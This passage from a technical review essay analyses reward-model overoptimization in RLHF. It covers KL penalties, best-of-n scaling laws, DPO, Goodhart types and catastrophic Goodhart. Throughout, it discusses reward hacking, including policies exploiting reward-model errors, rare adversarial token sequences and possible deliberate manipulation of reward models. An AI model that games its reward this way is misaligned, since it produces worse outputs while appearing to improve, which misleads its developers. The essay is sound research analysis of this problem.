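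*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), on scientific argumentation, trains for 1,000 steps with a KL target of 0.03. It multiplies β by 1.5 when the divergence is more than 20% above the target and divides it by 1.5 when it is more than 20% below, keeping β between 0.02 and 0.15. The target is numerically a hundredth of the medical project's, but the units probably differ, so it may not be stricter. This project uses GRPO, and GRPO software usually averages the KL divergence over tokens instead of summing it over the response. If so, 0.03 nats per token would come to 15 nats over a 500-token response.

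Lambert says in the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that most developers have gone back from adjustable penalties to a small fixed β, and that many drop the penalty altogether when the reward is verifiable. The open-source training library open-instruct uses a fixed β of 0.05.

The clearest recent statement of a deliberate limit on reinforcement learning is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model. The report lists reward hacking among the problems inherent in reinforcement learning and says that success depends on reliable rewards. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used rules to check answers. For tasks without a reliable signal, it had people create examples for supervised training and ran reinforcement learning for only "hundreds of steps".

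The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover DeepSeek's model, gives the order of training. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of the first large round of reinforcement learning to prevent reward hacking. It added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety in a second round, after another stage of supervised training. The survey also attributes the delay to the preference rewards becoming feasible only once the model's reasoning skills were solid. Fear of reward hacking therefore explains the short training on unreliable rewards, but it may not explain the whole schedule.

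This is good evidence for claim (a). DeepSeek had the computing power to train for longer and did so where it trusted the reward, but it stopped after hundreds of steps where it didn't. That is about as many steps as InstructGPT and Llama 2 took, although batch sizes differ between projects. The human-written examples also gave the model a better starting point on those tasks, so it had less to learn from the reward.

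### Whether 20 nats is a long way

A short run can still move a policy far, and whether the published distances are small depends on what they are compared with. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, reaching a divergence of 14 nats takes about 3 million samples per prompt, 18 nats takes about 180 million, and 20 nats takes 1.3 billion. Stiennon and colleagues drew at most 512, for a divergence of 5.2 nats. By this measure, their trained policies moved far beyond what a developer could reach by sampling. But the team also trained a policy out to 250 nats to see what would go wrong, and the final models barely moved compared with that one.

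The comparison with best-of-n is also misleading, because a trained policy can increase its KL divergence from the reference model without gaining any reward. If it learns to open every response with a stock phrase that the reference model used once in a thousand responses, this adds 6.9 nats, even if the phrase has no effect on the reward. Best-of-n would not make such a phrase more common, because it selects responses only by their score.

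Ziegler and colleagues trained a small model on a reward they knew exactly, a classifier's estimate of how positive a text was, and calculated the highest average reward possible at each KL divergence. After 2 million continuations, the policies were still well below this maximum, but more training closed most of the gap. Policies at the same KL divergence can therefore have very different rewards, and KL divergence tends to overstate how strongly an unfinished run has optimized against the reward model.

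Length also matters because the KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at each token. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that longer responses therefore receive a larger penalty, which could stop a model from learning to reason at length. The same total can also describe very different changes. Spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, 20 nats is 0.02 nats per token, which would shift a choice between two equally likely words to about 60–40. A reader might not notice. The larger summarization model moved 14 nats in at most 48 tokens, or at least 0.29 nats per token, which is enough to shift every such choice to about 86–14. The sentiment model of Ziegler and colleagues had a target of 10 nats over 24 tokens, or 0.42 nats per token.

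These averages divide the change evenly across all tokens, but it may be concentrated in a few. In a 1,000-token response, raising the probability of each of ten tokens from one in seven to nearly one accounts for about 20 nats, even if the probabilities for the other 990 stay the same. If those ten tokens determine whether the model answers or refuses, the response is completely different.

Bai and colleagues found a large shift of this kind when they tested for gender bias. Their trained models were less than a tenth as likely as the original models to complete sentences like "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. This made the test nearly useless, so they reworded it. On the reworded test, the trained models' biases correlated very strongly with those of the underlying language models. The biases looked much like those of a language model sampled at a lower temperature, which makes likely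 words even likelier. So training had made one kind of completion much rarer but had changed the models' gender associations little.

A few nats are also enough to change behaviour drastically. In their work on news summaries, Ziegler and colleagues counted how often a summary began with the first three words of the article. The untrained model did so 10.4% of the time, and the model trained with human feedback 77.6% of the time. Sorting all summaries into those that copy the opening and those that do not gives a minimum cost for this change:

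0.776 × ln(0.776 / 0.104) + 0.224 × ln(0.224 / 0.896) ≈ 1.25 nats

The full divergence must be at least 1.25 nats, because sorting responses into groups can only hide differences. That figure is still below the limit for best-of-16, and it accounts for a change that anyone reading the summaries would notice immediately.

One argument that the changes are small comes from Bai and colleagues. They found that for much of training, the proxy score rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in score took four times the divergence. They explained this by treating the policy as the starting model plus a small change. The average score then grows in proportion to the size of the change, while KL divergence grows with the square of that size because it starts at its minimum of zero. Since the pattern held for most of training, they concluded that the policy mostly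 stays in the range where this approximation works. They also speculated that training in this range might focus the model on a subset of its existing behaviours instead of teaching it new skills.

The pattern does fit small changes, but it fits large ones too. Suppose the reference model's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The policy that gets the highest average score for a given KL divergence then improves on the reference model by exactly

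σ · √(2 · KL)

This holds at any distance. At 18 nats the gain is six standard deviations, a score the reference model would reach about once in a billion tries. A straight line on this kind of graph is therefore weak evidence that the policy stayed close to the reference model.

The KL penalty is also computed only on the training prompts, so it may do little to protect other abilities, such as the benchmark skills that InstructGPT lost. In a test with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues penalized divergence from the original GPT-3 and raised β to 2, a hundred times the usual weight. The proxy score dropped sharply, and the benchmark results still did not fully recover. Mixing pretraining text into the training, a separate way of keeping a model near its starting point, worked much better. They used eight pretraining examples for every response that the policy wrote.

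Claim (a) is right about the length of training, but the distances don't support it. Preference training usually lasts hundreds or a few thousand batches, and DeepSeek kept it short on purpose. But a distance of 14 nats over a 48-token summary is a substantial change by most standards. Whether it counts as weak optimization depends on how much further the policy could move before the summaries got worse.

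### Why reinforcement learning stays close without a penalty

Anthropic's policies typically stayed within 100 nats of the starting model even though the penalty for moving away subtracted almost nothing from their reward, so something else must have kept them close. Short training is part of the explanation. Reinforcement learning itself may also favour solutions near the starting model, a tendency that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal call "RL's Razor".

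As Lambert summarizes their work, they compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates a fixed set of examples. When both methods reached the same performance on a new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning had moved less and kept more of its earlier skills. The KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task, predicted the amount of forgetting with an R² of 0.96. In other words, it accounted for 96% of the variation. (They averaged over the original model's responses, whereas the penalty in RLHF averages over the trained policy's.)

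Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in at least two ways that could explain the gap: the model learns from its own responses, and training makes bad responses less likely as well as good ones more likely. Learning from the model's own responses explained the whole gap, and making bad responses less likely had no discernible effect.

Suppose, for example, that a model can solve a problem in two ways. It uses the first in 10% of its attempts and the second in 0.1%, and fails in the rest. If both solutions earn the same reward, reinforcement learning makes both more likely and keeps their ratio at 100 to 1. The trained policy always succeeds, using the first solution 99% of the time. It has moved ln(1 / 0.101), or 2.3 nats, and no policy that always succeeds can be closer to the original. Now suppose a teacher's examples all use the second solution. A model that learns to imitate them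 perfectly moves ln(1 / 0.001), or 6.9 nats, for the same success rate.

Lambert gives two more results that fit this account. In a public training log for OLMo-2-7B, an open model trained with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty, the reward climbed over about a million responses, while the divergence rose and then fluctuated. In a visual navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues, training used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right" instead. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. This experiment supports the account only indirectly, because it measured generalization rather than distance from the starting model.

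The tendency to stay close to the starting model gives less protection when the reward model is faulty. In the example, the policy stops moving once every attempt succeeds, because nothing is left to gain. A reward model hardly ever gives two responses exactly the same score, so there is nearly always something left to gain. Suppose the second solution is a trick that the reward model mistakenly scores at 1.1, while the honest solution scores 1 and a failure scores 0. In idealized training with no penalty and a step size of 0.01, the policy gets a high score 94% of the time by step 500 and uses the trick in only 1.5% of its responses. The trick does not overtake the honest solution until about step 4,600. Staying close to the starting model delays the failure ninefold here, and a developer who stops after a few hundred steps would probably never see it.

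## How true quality changes as optimization against a fixed reward model increases

Finding the point where more optimization starts to do harm requires deliberately pushing a policy past it while continuing to measure true quality. Stiennon and colleagues did this using human judges. They took a reward model from partway through their project and trained a series of policies against it, with KL penalties ranging from strong to weak. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with those the original posters had written.

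Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labelers' ratings fell further and further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher predictions went with lower ratings. So claim (b), that optimizing harder against the same reward model makes the results worse, holds for human judges, at least beyond some point.

The policy that moved 250 nats, far beyond that point, had settled on a template that scored well and was filling in the details from each post. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". In its summary of a post about a broken fridge, the landlord "stubbornly postponees" the repair. Most of the published samples also contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting" and a closing plea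 such as "pls halp". The samples still convey the rough gist of each post.

That reward model was trained on about 47,000 comparisons. The optimized policies that supplied summaries for them had each moved at most 3.2 nats from their starting model, so the 250-nat policy was far outside the range the training data covered.

The project's final policies moved only 14 and 18 nats, and at 14 nats the final reward model was still informative. In 62% of pairs of summaries from that policy, it picked the one a labeler preferred, compared with 70% for pairs from a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations. Labelers also agreed with each other less often, 60% of the time instead of 71%, although the 60% figure is uncertain by about six points. Much of the reward model's drop in accuracy may be because the trained policy's summaries were harder to tell apart.

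Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 samples, comparing three reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. Summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those chosen by any of the reward models. Overoptimization therefore also happens with measures that aren't learned.

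### Replacing the judges with a gold model

Human ratings are expensive, so the summarization experiment could show little more than the shape of the curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers used 90,000 of the pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing.

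They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and had the gold model score the results. They used both best-of-n sampling, with n up to 60,000, and reinforcement learning with PPO. In nearly all the PPO runs they set the KL penalty to zero.

The true score rose and then fell under both methods. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true score over the starting policy is approximately

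best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the results, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how fast the true score rises, and β measures how strongly that rise weakens as the distance d increases. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so d is roughly proportional to the length of training.

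Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats, or about best-of-1,400), where the gain is 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score. Best-of-16 already gains 0.99, and best-of-60,000 still gains 1.16. The gain does not fall to zero until 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so best-of-n would need too much compute to do much harm.

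Reinforcement learning can go further. Again using invented values, with α at 1 and β at 0.4, the gain in true quality peaks at 1.8 at 20 nats and falls to zero at 148 nats. Training can reach such distances, since the summarization policy reached 250 nats.

Let x be the distance d divided by its value at the peak. Whatever the constants are, the gain as a share of the peak gain is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − ln x) for reinforcement learning.

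| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 44% | 60% |
| 1/4 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 9 | −300% | −30% |

A quarter of the KL divergence means half the distance d, and so about half the training steps. A developer who stops reinforcement learning halfway to the peak gets 85% of the possible improvement. One who trains for twice as long as the peak requires keeps 61%, and one who trains for 2.7 times as long keeps none. Stopping too early loses less improvement than stopping too late, which matters most to a developer who doesn't know where the peak is. Developers therefore have good reason to optimize weakly even against a good reward model, so their doing so is poor evidence that their reward models are bad.

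The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the one for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be exactly right, because its slope is infinite at d = 0, which makes the 60% in the table's first row doubtful. They kept that formula because the alternatives either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. Both curves are averages over many prompts, and the true score for a single prompt can jump up and down as n grows.

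Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. The two methods looked more alike in plots of the true score against the proxy score rather than KL divergence. This fits the results of the summarization project, where human judges found PPO and best-of-n policies about equally good at the same average reward.

The comparison also bears on davidad's worry that reinforcement learning breaks correlations that filtering keeps. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger increase in proxy score than best-of-n did to reach the same true score, as davidad would have expected, but its true score later peaked higher.

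### What moves the peak

With larger reward models, true quality peaked higher and after more optimization. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew.

The position of that peak is an exponential function of α/β, so a small improvement in the reward model can move it a long way. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the reinforcement learning peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises the gain at the peak by a quarter. The same proportional change in β would move a best-of-n peak by only 31%. A KL divergence of 30 nats would be past the peak with the first reward model but short of it with the second, so we can't tell from the KL divergence alone whether optimization is weak.

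Training the reward model on more data also raised the true score and reduced overoptimization, though Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and repeating the same data helped little. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss, or average prediction error, of 0.693 on held-out comparisons. Training once on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and training on them four times lowered it to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger reward models did not need noticeably less data to do much better than chance, but this contradicted other results inside OpenAI and may be an artifact of the setup.

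There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, whether that loss is due to the model's size or its training data. If this held reliably, developers could use the held-out loss to estimate how far to optimize, without training a policy past the peak in true quality.

Policy size made little difference, although a more capable policy could plausibly find faults in the reward model sooner. When the researchers compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same. The larger policy started from a higher true score and gained less. This is somewhat reassuring, but they tested only two sizes, both small by current standards. They warn that the formulas may not hold for policies capable of deliberately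 manipulating the reward model.

### What the KL penalty adds

Gao and colleagues ran one set of experiments with a KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. A strong penalty made the policy settle at a certain KL divergence, but the true score at any given divergence was the same whatever the penalty's weight. The penalty's effect on the true score was therefore like that of early stopping.

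At the same KL divergence, penalized runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalized ones, as the theory would suggest, because the ideal penalized policy has the highest possible proxy score for its KL divergence. In this experiment, the higher proxy scores did not come with higher gold scores. The two kinds of training produced different policies that were equally good by the gold model's measure.

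If the result holds generally, the penalty protects against overoptimization only by stopping the policy near the peak, not by steering it towards better ways of scoring well. The developer has to find a weight that does this, which requires some check on the true score. InstructGPT's developers had people rate policies trained with different weights. Gleave's suggestion that the penalty might be enough to make RLHF work would then depend on whether someone can tell when quality has started to fall.

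Gao and colleagues say that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", which are settings such as the learning rate. PPO also discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version of itself, which indirectly slows its drift from the reference model. This restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and the researchers did not know why. The result also cannot hold for every reward model, because if a proxy were nearly identical to the gold model, a higher proxy score at the same distance from the reference model would have to mean a higher true score.

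### The same decline without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on people's comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), rearranges the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty to express a response's score as β · ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here β is again the weight of the KL penalty.

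Subtracting one response's score from another's cancels that term, so the policy's own probabilities can supply the difference that the Bradley–Terry model uses. Training adjusts those probabilities to fit the comparisons, and the policy serves as its own reward model. Training doesn't require the policy to generate responses and uses no reinforcement learning.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) showed that overoptimization can also happen with DPO, so it doesn't require a policy to search for faults in a frozen reward model. The researchers trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons from the Reddit summarization project. They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which differ in how they penalize wrong predictions, and tried seven values of β with each.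 They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones for 256 posts.

The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose limits on KL divergence, the policies often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse before any of the data was repeated. The win rate also rose and fell with a different model, Gemma 2, and with Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding a penalty for length changed the curve but did not prevent the decline.

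The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But the best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of those two formulas is better. With 256 posts, each win rate is also uncertain by about three percentage points.

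The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it and showed little or no decline with IPO. This seems to conflict with the finding that policy size hardly matters. A likely explanation is that in DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models withstood more optimization in the gold-model experiments.

Among models of the same size, those that predicted the comparisons more accurately did not write better summaries. For these methods at least, an ordinary accuracy test does not show how much optimization is safe.

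Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference model gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain one comparison favoring the first over the second and one favoring the second over the first. Any policy that gives those two responses equal probability then minimizes DPO's loss. It could give them 50% each, or it could give them 5% each and put the remaining 90% on the third response, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods shifted a lot of probability to sequences that were not in the data.

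This is an imperfect test of claim (b), because there is no frozen reward model and extra training steps also bring in new data. But it shows that moving further from the reference model can lower quality even without a search for high scores.

### How much data a larger KL budget needs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much preference data it takes to make further optimization worthwhile. Their answer, published in September 2026, is that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true score grows roughly in proportion to

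√min(ln M, K)

The lower of the two limits determines the gain. When the budget K is well below ln M, letting the policy move further could increase the gain. When K is above ln M, increasing K brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

The proof uses a simple model in which each possible response's true score is drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy with a budget of K nats can then gain at most σ√(2K), by the bell-curve formula given earlier.

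The second limit is the number of responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives the mean true score on average. The policy therefore can do no better than pick the best response in the data that suits the prompt. The best of N draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. This bound is 3.7 standard deviations for a thousand draws and only 5.3 for a million.

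Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can come close to this limit by using the M comparisons to compare about √(2M) responses in every possible pair. This gives a complete ranking, from which the policy can pick the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. The logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M, so with plenty of data the gain is at least about 1/√2 of the upper limit. When labels are noisy, ranking responses by their share of wins makes the gain grow in the same way.

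Since the usable budget is about ln M, doubling it means roughly squaring the amount of data. A thousand comparisons would support about 7 nats, and a million about 14. Going from one to the other raises the achievable gain by only 41%. The next doubling, to 28 nats, would take a trillion comparisons. (These figures assume that every response suits every prompt. If only a fraction p do, pM replaces M.)

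The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. The proxies had 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true score that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxies, the square root of ln M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself.

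Growth with data was clearly slow, but its exact form is less certain. Plain ln M accounted for 99.0% of the variation with the smallest proxies, and it fitted slightly better than the proposed formula when the labels were noisy. The proposed formula fitted significantly better for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. Each fit used ten reward models. The researchers increased the data by raising the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the amount and variety of data rose together.

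They also reweighted the sampled responses using the formula for the best penalized policy and got similar results. They did not train any policies or use human preferences.

If the number of labels needed grows exponentially with the KL budget, as it does in this proof, Karpathy and Gleave have the stronger argument against the engineering reading of RLHF. But the proof assumes that comparisons are chosen without knowing which responses are good, which excludes the engineers' main remedy of collecting labels on the policy's latest outputs. It also assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, while a real reward model generalizes from one good explanation to similar ones. The slow growth in the experiments is therefore stronger evidence than the proof.

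### What a gold model cannot show

A gold model can show how far a policy can be optimized against a proxy before the proxy stops tracking the gold model, but it can't reveal errors that the gold model shares with human judges. The gold model that Gao and colleagues used was trained on the choices of InstructGPT's labelers. If those labelers tended to prefer confident answers, including false ones, the gold model probably learned to give such answers higher scores. A policy that became more confidently wrong would then get higher gold scores and appear to be improving. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this source of overoptimization.

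One of their published examples shows the gold model making a mistake. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned the right answer, a sponge, which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, as expected from overoptimization. Best-of-30,000 returned a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, making it a better answer than the sponge by the experiment's definition of quality.

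Gold and proxy models may also resemble each other more than either resembles a person. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, both had the GPT-3 architecture, and the labels contained no noise. A proxy trained on people's inconsistent choices might fail sooner. Aouad and colleagues reduced this problem by using different model families for the gold model and the proxies, and by repeating some experiments with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noise-free ones. But a gold model is itself a reward model, so its scores become less reliable as responses differ more from those it was trained on. They are therefore least reliable when optimization is strongest, which is where they are most needed to measure the decline.

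The experiment by Stiennon and colleagues avoids these problems because people judged the results. The researchers had also trained their labelers carefully, and in one check the labelers agreed with them 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. But a summary of a short Reddit post is easy to check by reading the post. When work is harder to check, its real quality could start to fall well before people's ratings of it do.

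## Which errors in the reward model get exploited

With too much optimization, the true score stops rising and starts to fall, and it can end up below its starting value. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible responses to a prompt. The reference model writes a good response 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 because it also rewards a spurious feature that the bad response has a lot of.

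This reward model would look good in testing. Given two different responses from the reference model, it scores the better one higher 92% of the time, and its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with true quality.

The exponential formula gives the effect of training. Take the good response as the baseline, with a weight of 0.49. At β = 0.05, the mediocre response, which scores 0.14 lower, has a weight of 0.49 × e^(−0.14/0.05) = 0.030. The bad response scores 0.02 higher, so its weight is 0.02 × e^(0.02/0.05) = 0.030. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 89.2%, 5.4% and 5.4%, and the average quality is

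0.892 × 0.9 + 0.054 × 0.6 + 0.054 × 0.4 = 0.857

| β | Good response | Mediocre response | Bad response | Average quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 89.2% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.857 | 0.47 |
| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.555 | 2.3 |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.40 | 3.9 |

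A difference in score has little effect until β falls to about the size of that difference. The reward model correctly scores the good response 0.14 points above the mediocre one, and this difference takes effect first. Its mistake is a difference of only 0.02 points, so it takes over later, at a lower β. Best-of-n sampling follows the same pattern, with average quality falling from 0.844 at n = 4 to 0.537 at n = 64.

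As 1/β increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy score and quality among the responses the policy currently writes. Average quality therefore rises while higher scores tend to go with higher quality, levels off if the scores stop being informative, and falls only if higher scores tend to go with lower quality. In this example, the covariance starts out positive and reaches zero at β ≈ 0.035, where the decline begins. Below that β, the policy almost never writes the mediocre response, and the reward model ranks the other two in the wrong order.

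### Noise and unfamiliar responses

Many errors never become misleading in this way. Suppose the proxy score U is the true score V plus an error X that has nothing to do with quality. If V and X both follow bell curves, the expected true score of a response with proxy score u is

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Gao and colleagues prove this formula and show that it holds approximately when the error is confined to a narrow range. If V and X both average zero and have the same variance, a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true score of 2. If the error's standard deviation is twice the true score's, the expected true score is 0.8. The noise slows the improvement, but a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true score.

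The exponential formula leads to the same conclusion. Because exp((V + X)/β) equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), the policy shifts towards quality exactly as far as it would with a perfect reward model. The noise only adds to the KL divergence, doubling the amount needed to reach a given true score when V and X have the same variance.

Since true scores did fall in their experiments, Gao and colleagues concluded that independent noise of this kind could not be the whole explanation. They turned to a classification of Goodhart effects that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018. It has four types:

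- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for noise, as in the formula above.
- Extremal: the relation between score and quality breaks down outside the familiar range. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.
- Causal: the score depends on something that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
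- Adversarial: the policy deliberately manipulates the reward model.

Gao and colleagues expect the extremal effect to cause most of the decline. They attribute the constant β in their formulas for the true score (not the KL weight) mainly to this effect, and they interpret its smaller value in larger reward models as a gain in robustness. Regressional effects appear in the other constant, α, as a slower rise in the true score. Causal effects should look similar to regressional ones, and the models were not capable enough for adversarial ones. These attributions are interpretations of fitted curves, since nobody sorted the individual errors by type. But OpenAI had seen optimized policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones, which fits the extremal account.

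### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent errors can still undo all the gains from training if they are occasionally enormous. This can happen when their distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns have heavy tails, unlike bell curves.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if proxy scores are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any average proxy score, however high, at any KL divergence, however small. To construct one, pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t. This adds roughly c points or more to the average, and the cost is about

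(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(U > t)]

Suppose scores exceed t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average score and takes 0.15 nats of KL divergence. Raising the probability of a score above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, but takes only 0.0003 nats. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, adding 10 points to the average would take at least 50 nats.

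If true scores have light tails, a policy this close to the reference model can hardly be better than it, so almost all of its proxy gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The KL penalty doesn't prevent it, because with heavy-tailed proxy scores the average of exp(U/β) is infinite at every β, so no policy maximizes the penalized reward.

They prove a similar result for filtering. With light tails, a response with a very high total score is usually both good and helped by a lucky error. With heavy tails, a single huge error is the more likely cause. For example, suppose true scores and ordinary errors both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one response in 10,000 mistakenly receives an extra 100 points whatever its quality. Responses that score above 3 have an average true score of 1.74. Those that score above 10 are nearly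 all responses that received the extra points, and their average true score is zero. As the cutoff rises, the average true score therefore rises and then falls back to where it began, but it doesn't fall further because the errors are independent of quality.

If the error instead has light tails and is independent of quality, and true scores have no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises the average true score without limit.

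Training may never find a policy with an infinite proxy score, even if one exists. In the example with a threshold of 1,000, a run that samples 256,000 responses, as InstructGPT's did, has less than a 0.03% chance of drawing one of the high-scoring responses from the reference model. Kwa and colleagues also say that the outcome depends on how training unfolds. They think training is more likely to find such a policy when developers hold KL divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once most of the proxy score comes from rare hacks, the policy can gain more by making those hacks more extreme while ordinary responses get worse.

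### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. One has 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's scores on the chat responses. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

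Random samples seldom include extreme scores, so the team also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method from jailbreak research. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the chat model. It was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and would raise the average score by 0.026 points. If scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average score by more than five standard deviations.

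This is reasonable evidence that the tails are light, though it covers only two models. A fault that appears once in a million responses has less than a 2% chance of showing up among 16,000. A better search might also find higher scores. Light-tailed scores don't guarantee light-tailed errors either, because extreme errors could cancel extreme true scores, though Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely.

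Light tails seem to conflict with the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, since light-tailed independent errors should never lower the true score. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality. Gans's example has this feature: the reward model underrates the good response by 0.28 and the mediocre one by 0.12, but overrates the bad one by 0.24. (OpenAI's reward models might also have had heavier tails than the open ones.)

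Dependence can cause a decline even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues imagine true scores on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exactly right about any response with a true score above 1 or below −1. For those in between, it adds an error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest proxy scores then go to middling responses with lucky errors. By direct calculation, responses with a proxy score above 1 have an average true score of 0.74, while those above 4 average only 0.32. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit under extreme selection as 0. It is actually 1, because the best of the middling responses need the least luck, but the true score still stops far short of what a perfect reward model would achieve.)

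They conclude that RLHF's success "cannot be explained solely by the KL regularization in its objective". This counts against Gleave's suggestion that the KL penalty might be enough. Weak optimization could still explain the success, since short training runs and small numbers of samples also limit how far a policy can optimize against the reward model.

### Errors among the best responses

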